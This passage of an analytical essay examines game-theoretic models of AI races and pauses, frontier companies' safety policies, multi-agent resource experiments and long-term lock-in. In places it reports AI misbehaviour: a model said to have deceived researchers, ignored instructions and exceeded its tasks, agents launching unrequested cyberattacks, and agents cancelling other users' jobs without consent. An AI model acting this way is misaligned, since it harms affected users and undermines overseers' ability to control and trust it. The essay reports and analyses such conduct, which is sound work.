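Let *C* be the cost of catastrophe, with a safe win worth 1. If the winner takes everything and a lead is fairly decisive, their formulas give these results for equal states:

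- Below a cost of 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The lower figure falls to about 0.8 if winning is worth less or if a lead predicts the winner less reliably.

Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states chose the same policy. The leader pauses once the cost exceeds about 1, even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has only a 10% chance of winning if both pause, but racing while the leader pauses raises this to 33%, so it keeps racing until the cost reaches 3.7. When the cost is between these two values, the leader pauses but is still exposed to a rival that races. A lead can therefore make a mutual pause harder to reach, even though it makes restraint easier for the leader.

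The prize may also be smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that a race would lead to war or a loss of control, but they cite analysts who think that any advantage would be brief. Spies could steal the leader's methods, and countermeasures might protect a rival's nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If *W* falls from 10 to 5 in the essay's model while the loss from catastrophe stays at 90, the threshold drops from 10% to about 5%.

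### More than two developers

Adding developers does not change the threshold in the essay's model, because the threshold comes from comparing a pause that everyone keeps with one that a single developer breaks. But the confidence each developer needs in its rivals rises quickly. Suppose the danger is 20%, developers decide independently, all who build are equally likely to win, and everyone else loses 10. Each developer must then think each rival at least 44% likely to pause if there are two developers, 65% if there are three, and 84% if there are six.

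In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of AI races in which teams save time by neglecting safety. Based on that work, Roussel and colleagues expect that additional players would narrow the conditions under which a pause is rational.

Developers can also speed up by small amounts. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that goes slightly faster improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, while its rivals bear most of the added danger. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe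 from 75% to 4.1%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until labs in the model chose that pace, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparisons between policies are more informative. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three. Each lab also races harder when there are more of them.

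### Does a second project add to the danger?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic, arguing that if a catastrophe would hit everyone equally, its size cannot deter a developer whose rival is already racing. In Tan's model, when the rival builds, building is worth −*pD* and pausing is worth −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *D* is the damage it would do, and *W* is the loss from pausing while the rival builds if no catastrophe occurs. Because *pD* appears in both payoffs, it has no effect on the choice. Tan adds that a larger potential catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which developers rationally deploy AI at an expected loss, and that smaller accidents along the way would not stop them.

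Tan contrasts this result with that of Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before a race begins. The two results are compatible because a stag hunt has both a good and a bad equilibrium, and Tan describes the bad one. But Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, and developers who are already racing can still talk to each other and stop together. Tan's result therefore shows that quitting a race unilaterally is irrational, but it does not show that rivals cannot quit together.

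The cancellation also depends on a second project adding no danger of its own. The philosophy teacher's essay assumes this too, on the grounds that the first superintelligence would prevent or defeat any later one. Suppose instead that each project has an independent chance *p* of causing the catastrophe. The total danger when both build is then 2*p* − *p*², and joining the race is worse than staying out if

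*p* > *W* ÷ *D*.

With *D* = 9*W*, this is about 11%. Above that level, each side should pause even if it is certain that the other will build, so no trust is needed. The author accepted, in a reply to a reader, that pausing could become the only equilibrium over a wide range if a loser's AI were also dangerous. Whether a second project would add that much danger depends on how completely the first superintelligence could control what followed, which nobody knows.

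### Rivals who can respond

In most of these models each side chooses only once, but a real developer can watch its rivals and change course. Abraham and colleagues also study a game in which advanced AI may arrive in any round. If countries punish acceleration by accelerating themselves, patient countries can sustain restraint as long as it leaves them better off than a mutual race would until advanced AI arrives. The threat works best while advanced AI is unlikely to arrive soon, because otherwise a country that accelerates may win before its rival can punish it.

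Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can hold back by "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If safety research moves at half of the firms' top speed, one set of figures from the paper gives three ranges for the hazard, a measure of how quickly disaster tends to strike:

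| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Permanent pacing cannot last |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above 1 | Pacing is possible, but permanent racing is not |

Faster progress in safety and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. The labs in Gan's model, by contrast, choose one research share and keep to it, so they cannot respond when a rival speeds up. This probably explains much of the difference between the two papers and suggests that restraint depends heavily on how quickly developers can react.

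Firms can react only to what they can see. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with a constant hazard of 0.9, permanent pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm and a mutual race is worth 0.345. A firm that raced without its rival ever noticing would get 0.417. A firm therefore gains by cheating if it stays hidden for long enough, but not if the rival discovers it quickly and starts to race. If the hazard is above 1, pacing can last no matter how long the rival would take to notice cheating.

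More information about rivals can also increase risk. Roussel and colleagues report that in the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that knew too much about each other's progress took greater risks. A team that learns it is just behind may be tempted to skip safety work. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, also studies how incomplete knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. This work concerns information about how close the race is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's findings concern information about whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace. Ideally, developers would learn whether rivals are keeping to that pace without learning how close the race is.

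Checking for cheating may be difficult in practice, because inspectors who measure a model's capabilities also learn who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current methods of assessing its capabilities are imprecise. A full stop might be easier to verify than a slowdown, because any large training run would then be a violation.

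## How have AI developers' promises of restraint held up?

Nobody can yet enforce a pause on AI developers, but the leading companies have said in writing when they would hold back voluntarily. The models above suggest that a developer that expects its rivals to race will avoid promises that bind it whatever the others do. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, partly because of its competitors. But later that year, OpenAI cancelled a new model over safety concerns and Anthropic delayed one.

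### Anthropic's unconditional promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until the company had safeguards that made the risk acceptable. The commitment applied even if every other developer went ahead without safeguards.

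Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and sets out the company's own plans beside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of them is RAND Security Level 4, a strict standard for protecting models from theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

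Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
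| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | Match or exceed the competitors' precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Both promises to delay fit the earlier models of a clear leader and of a stag hunt, but neither covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but doesn't commit to it. It also admits it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

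### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to lower its requirements, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

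The condition about overall risk gives less protection if several developers rely on it. Suppose a careless developer's system carries a 10% risk of disaster, and four other developers could each add an independent 1% risk by relaxing their safeguards. Each can truthfully argue that it would raise the total only from 10% to 10.9%, but if all four relax their safeguards, the total rises to about 13.5%. Anthropic calls this sort of argument "marginal risk analysis". If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve.

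A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 text was not much of a commitment anyway, because OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to the most dangerous level of capability.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. It identifies capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. When it introduced the February version, Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that companies working together would establish common standards. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. According to the outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest changes are an improvement, but the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.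 When a rival gets ahead, a company that judges its own risks can become more lenient without changing its written policy, and outsiders may not notice.

### How much did competition matter?

Anthropic said competition was one reason for its change. In the policy, it attributes the change to a "collective action problem" and argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic had also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

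But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It had not yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with a careless rival, but it withdrew the promise because it thought it might soon have to.

Anthropic also said it made the rewrite because fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid, and because it could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. A company may also find it easier to blame competitors than to admit that it could not meet its own standard or did not want to lose revenue. The published documents do not show how much each reason mattered.

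In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Wall Street Journal was oversimplifying, but not wrong, when it blamed competitive pressure. He reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's safety promises. If rival developers come to share this distrust, each will have less confidence that a promise to pause would last and more reason to keep building.

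Anthropic has loosened other rules without mentioning competitors. In May 2025, it decided that the security standard for its current models need not cover sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers lay elsewhere. In July 2026, it revised its threshold for automated research so that a steady overall pace of progress would not count as the acceleration it was worried about, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Both decisions make it easier for Anthropic to carry on, but that alone does not show that competition caused them.

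### Models that companies held back

Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a few organizations, saying it was too good at finding software flaws to release safely to the public. Those organizations used it to find and fix many flaws in their own systems. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement self-serving and noted that a British group had found OpenAI's latest public model just as powerful. If the group was right, withholding Mythos did little to stop attackers, who could use OpenAI's model instead. Anthropic lost some sales but kept the model and could decide later who else should use it.

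OpenAI said in 2026 that it slows down when needed. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. However, OpenAI may have given up less than it appears, because a model that ignores instructions is also a poor product and the company had launched GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier.

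That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He believed current models could teach them a great deal, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. But the only step Anthropic took alone was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei wanted companies, and then governments, to coordinate on limits to speed so that nobody would have to give up a commercial advantage.

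Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that in November Anthropic had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, and would try a 14-day waiting period before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

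Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how far waiting periods would delay two milestones if they applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

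Because Anthropic's other research continues, the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. All of these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland also expects making the risk very small to take many years of slower progress, while Amodei estimates a year or two. Even by Amodei's estimate, Anthropic's delay provides only a small part of the time researchers need.

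Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its share price rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because the delay was short and rumours had spread over the weekend, unconfirmed by the company, that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

### Should a careful developer stay in the race?

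Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research, while less careful developers carried on. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set this sort of example without being in the lead, though less powerfully.

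Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both admissions against him, arguing that Anthropic's race for better models makes other companies race too, and that Anthropic could encourage good practices from second place. The objection is serious because the argument that others would go ahead anyway takes their speed as given, as Tan's model does. If rivals are hurrying partly because of Anthropic, a slowdown by Anthropic would slow them somewhat too.

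In September 2026, after AI agents launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for, the UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI methods. Bengio complained that companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe but say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published two weeks later, Bengio (2026) urges employees who put safety first to resign. He rejects the argument that the United States has to beat China, and the similar argument that each American company makes about the others. He writes that every company claims only it would use the technology morally, but that no company or country is prepared to build it safely. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic. Coxon described colleagues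 there as resigned to the race and said they had concluded that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

Bengio grants that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. Resignations could also have a selection effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them regularly press for caution. If half of that group leaves, its share of the researchers falls from 20% to about 11%, even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind. The company might work more slowly for a while, but fewer people would object to its plans.

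Bengio thinks little would be lost if safety staff left AI companies, because their work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against this view, since the company dropped the product because of problems it found in its own tests. But a company can cancel one release without slowing its research. Bengio wants people who leave to consider working at LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, or at similar organizations. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

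### Restraint that depends on China

Governments attach similar conditions to restraint. Donald Trump said in early November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. That condition allows some restraint even if China does nothing, because if the United States were six months ahead, it could slow down by six months without falling behind. But nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and each side may expect the other to use a slowdown to catch up.

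Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland argues that the United States should pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would have it resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then proceed as slowly as it can without losing. If the race is a stag hunt, a pause could help by making China more confident that both sides will hold back. It would hurt the United States if China used the time to catch up and then refused to agree.

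The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments form a similar view of the danger, but it would not reveal whether either was secretly training a new model.

Bengio recalled an earlier attempt at joint control, the United States' 1946 offer to place atomic weapons under international authority. The plan failed within a year, in his view because neither side would leave the race first.

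### AI agents that share a budget

Researchers can't rerun the race between AI companies under different rules, but they can do this with groups of AI agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. In one set of 25 scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked for a list of computing jobs to be done overnight. They shared an allowance of computing that was too small for all of the jobs. The experimenters compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each researcher had a separate agent, and measured the value of the completed work against the best possible plan:

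| Share of the best possible result | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

A race to grab computing power does not explain most of this gap. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16. Larger teams also lost value by spending the allowance on jobs they never finished. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with such interference usually had better overall results than other trials of the same scenario, so taking resources from others did not always make the group worse off.

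Adding a team leader improved the Claude teams' results at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. In another set of scenarios, separate agents had to find urgent appointments at a full clinic. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% a single agent achieved without those instructions. Much of the original gap between the teams and the single agent therefore came from poor procedures, and the agents could do better without anyone forcing them to cooperate.

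The experiments show that agents with different users can waste a shared resource even if none of them wants to harm the others, but the results are weak evidence about rival AI companies. The agents had no profits at stake, no prize for finishing first and no catastrophe to avoid, so a company might ignore advice that the agents followed. The agents also gained nothing by leaving computing power unused, so they had no reason to save it for a better-informed decision later.

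Agents that reason alike can also make the same bad choice when each would gain by choosing differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added a warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and the average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

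Giving agents different information can help a group complete more tasks. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that all received the same record of past results. Groups running one model, Sol, completed 6.00 tasks on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number.

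AI companies that used similar models for strategic advice could likewise all make the same misjudgment at once. On the roads, the agents all avoided the route they expected others to take, which made the warning false. In a stag hunt, a shared warning that rivals were about to race could instead become true because the companies acted on it.

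## What could make restraint last, and which options would that close?

AI companies make their promises of restraint depend on what their competitors do, because no company can control the others. For restraint to last, something has to take away the reward for getting ahead. Assadi sees only three things that could do this worldwide: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong defensive advantage. Any of them could also settle important questions for a very long time, so people who want to keep options open have to ask which options each one would close.

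### World government

A government can forbid a practice that makes its users richer or stronger and punish anyone who adopts it. In the earlier example of two canners who share a river, either could raise his income from 10 to 14 by overfishing. A reliable fine of more than 4 would remove that temptation, so neither canner would have reason to fear that the other would overfish.

States might hand power to a world government voluntarily. International bodies mostly rely on rewards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons. The agency would need the power to use force before it could govern. Assadi adds that the push for world government might come from a movement nobody expects. In the year 600, someone wondering who would unite the Middle East and North Africa would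 have compared the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam.

One country might also conquer the others. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar leap, perhaps caused by AI, could raise a country's share from 15%, roughly that of the United States or China, to about 95%. But several countries' economies might speed up together, and wealth doesn't guarantee victory. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

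A world government would then have to survive, because if it broke up after a million years, competition among its successors would still shape life on Earth for almost all the time the planet can support it. Hanson also warns of "rot", the tendency of firms, legal systems and software to get worse with age. A world government would have no competitor to replace it when it got worse.

### Agreements among many parties

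In the 1970s, fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya protected their stock without any outside authority. They limited licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Assadi takes the case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people often manage shared resources without either a state or private ownership.

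States find such bargains harder because they can't bind their future governments. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each side 10. War is worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker one, so both would do better to divide the land 60 to 40. But the larger share would make the stronger country even stronger. If the weaker one expects to lose another 15 next year as a result, peace is worth only 25 to it, less than the 30 it expects from war, so it does better to fight now.

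A deposit could solve this problem. If the stronger country deposited more than 15 with a third party and would forfeit the money by making a new demand, it would have no reason to make one. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed such deposits for climate treaties. Bostrom and Shulman suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce their agreement.

MacAskill describes a more ambitious version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Two countries would design all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to confirm that they do. This would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has today.

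Countries also bargain badly when they don't know each other's strength. A country may be unable to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack unless it reveals where its missiles are. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, might help. They might also let AI developers confirm that rivals are keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how close the race is.

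The same tools offer new ways to cheat. In 2015, a programming contest asked for nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate but secretly approved fakes. The winning program changed the amount of data the inspection compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could have earned credit for dismantling fakes while keeping real weapons. Assadi also doubts that advanced AI systems will easily prove their intentions to each other. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may not understand their own workings much better than people understand their own brains.

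Agreement would be easier if people had less to fight about. The richer people are, the less they usually gain from taking a little more, so greater wealth might make them less willing to risk a conflict. But this diminishing gain is a fact about human psychology, and it would not apply to agents with locust-like values, who never have enough.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how an agreement on AI might work. In the scenario it recommends, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The delay would give researchers ten more years, but it requires the two governments to trust or verify each other well before most of the tools above exist.

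### Defensive advantage

An owner who can easily defend a territory can leave it idle, or take a thousand years to decide how to use it, without needing a government or a treaty to hold off rivals. Distance might eventually provide such protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

Defenders have repeatedly lost their advantage as technology changed. MacAskill gives the examples of castles and trenches, which protected defenders until attackers found new methods. He thinks the advantage could last much longer once scientists have discovered nearly everything useful, because nobody would then invent a better means of attack. It is still unclear whether the final balance would favour defence.

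A lasting advantage would also make the first division of territory unusually important. If star systems went to whoever reached them first, the groups most powerful at the start could keep them indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners could later trade or give stars away, but the outcome would still depend heavily on the initial division. Secure ownership lets owners wait, but it gives everyone else more reason to hurry, because a star that nobody can take back is worth more to whoever arrives first.

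Owners would also remain exposed to the long-range weapons that Hanson describes, so a rival unable to capture a star could still blackmail its owner. Some dangers might spread everywhere. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone with the best possible technology could deliberately set off vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space that no local defence could stop.

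### From three doubts to a lower bound

Assadi combines doubts about the three conditions into a minimum probability of an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi doesn't give figures for these probabilities. If they were 70%, 60% and 50%, their product would be 21%. The true probability could be higher, because each condition only makes it possible to control competition. A world government, for example, might choose not to interfere. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. With a 10% chance that it doesn't, the 21% falls to about 19%.

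Someone with equal doubts about all three would need to be about 79% confident of each to bring the product below 1%. That confidence is harder to justify than it may seem, because the second and third figures must apply to a world where the earlier conditions have already failed. If states failed to form a world government because they distrusted each other, they would probably struggle to reach other agreements too. Raising the second figure from 60% to 90% increases the product to 31.5%.

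The calculation also assumes that competition is bound to decide the future if all three conditions fail, which someone could dispute. Selection might be too slow, or might happen to favour what people want anyway. If there were a one in four chance of such an outcome, the original 21% would fall to about 16%. Assadi's more modest conclusion still holds after these adjustments, because dismissing the possibility that competition will decide the future takes quite specific and confident beliefs.

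### When would an agreement come too late?

Hanson expects people near Earth to lose their power over distant colonists as progress slows, which leaves only a limited period for agreeing on the rules for settling space. That period begins when competing groups can first travel between the stars and ends once a varied enough group of colonists is too far away for threats and rewards from the centre to affect what happens there.

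An invented pursuit shows how quickly this can change. Suppose that an offender leaves at half the speed of light and the pursuers leave ten years later:

| Pursuers' speed | Length of the pursuit | Distance from home at capture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80c | 17 years | 13 light-years |
| 0.60c | 50 years | 30 light-years |
| 0.51c | 500 years | 255 light-years |
| 0.50c | no capture | no capture |

After 500 years the offender may have founded several colonies, each with its own ships. Weapons fired from home wouldn't stop them, because distant colonists can dodge by moving unpredictably.

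Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, study the same problem from the point of view of groups that want to escape control. They assume that future groups can turn any new resources into more factories, and conclude that escape and expansion would be fairly easy for any reasonably large spacefaring group. A group could flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light, or expand rapidly to claim as many resources as possible. A powerful group could also expand first to keep others from escaping.

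This last possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to delay settling space. Once people can escape, the surest way for the police force to keep them from taking the stars may be to occupy the stars first, which is the step it was supposed to postpone. Controlling launches would be much easier while everyone still lives in one solar system.

*Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, a post on the EA Forum, claims that a government in the solar system could not rule colonies beyond the nearest few stars for long, so it might prefer to bring resources home rather than settle there. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. That delay would discourage a government from founding colonies for its own benefit, but not a group that wanted to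 escape government.

Existing law offers only a weak starting point. The Outer Space Treaty limits states' territorial expansion into space (Haqq-Misra, 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*). *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the institutions built during the Cold War no longer do what their founders intended. *Is space a Global Common?* (Martinez and Johnson, 2026) describes declining international support for the idea that space belongs to everyone, which makes that idea less useful as a basis for new rules.

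One country might control access to space before the others agree on anything. A podcast by Forethought discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use that lead to keep its rivals out of space. Such a monopoly could prevent a race, but it would leave one government free to start settling space whenever it liked.

### Could an institution last for millions of years?

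Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse.

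Such an institution would first have to remember its purpose. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a complete artificial mind that understood the founders' intentions and consult it about new cases. The institution could keep copies in many places and correct errors by comparing them. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of giving a corrupted answer, a majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001% of the time. Comparing copies would not catch a mistake they all shared.

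An AI system's values can change as it learns, even if they were stored accurately. The institution could restart an original copy for important decisions, brief it on what had happened and compare its judgment with that of the current system. A very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, but it would then have to halt the philosophical progress that a long reflection is meant to produce.

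Finally, the institution would have to survive. Finnveden and colleagues think that one with unchallenged military and economic power could withstand natural disasters and watch everyone else closely enough to prevent rebellion. It would stop others from building rival institutions or leaving to settle space. The main threats would be alien civilizations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

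Alignment is the least certain step, since nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a chosen goal. The paper also covers only what people could build, and leaves open whether they would want to build it. But if the argument is roughly right, people could make restraint last, though they could also lock in a mistake for just as long.

A stable institution can still allow some change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest one that resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This design comes closest to what the long reflection requires. The institution's founders would still have to decide at the start who can vote and what counts as reflection, and those decisions might be the hardest to reverse.

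### Hanson's objection to the long reflection

Hanson argued in 2021 that the long reflection would need far more control than its supporters realise. People's small choices often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing every practically irreversible change for centuries would require a world government that interfered in ordinary life much more deeply than one that only had to control a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war.

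He also doubted that the waiting would ever end. People who grew up in an unchanging world devoted to discussion might come to think it ideal, and if leaving it required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change. Requiring unanimity would prevent a reckless group from acting alone, but it would also let a single reluctant group keep everyone else waiting. If 20 groups must all agree to end the reflection, and each is independently 90% likely to agree, the chance that they all do is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

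Selection would continue in the meantime. One reader of Hanson's essay worried that the ideas that spread best would take over, whatever their merits. A world government could stop an arms race without improving public debate.

The objection is strong against a plan to freeze society, but Ord's proposal is narrower. He wants humanity to be confident about its broad direction before each bold step that might fix a large part of its future. Humanity could allow ordinary social change while postponing sending ships to other stars. However, Ord's examples of such steps include the genetic improvement of human biology. Postponing that would mean restricting what individuals and families in every country could do, so the objection still partly applies to his proposal.

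Carlsmith worries about what a government would have to do to new competitors. He compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him. If authorities waited until an agent with dangerous values became powerful, they might be too late to stop it, but if they acted early, they would be suppressing someone who had not yet done anything. He also warns that people who call for central control tend to imagine a wise version of it, and may get tyranny or stagnation instead.

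Competition could also continue inside the government. Officials who want power for its own sake may rise above those who want it for some other purpose, so an institution built to contain locust-like values could slowly acquire them. Carlsmith still favours some limits on competition, but these worries imply that enforcing them could be as dangerous as the competition itself.

### Fewer rules

Ord guesses that the safest arrangement would be the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He does not propose a single world state. An authority more powerful than those rules require might become totalitarian or make bad values permanent.

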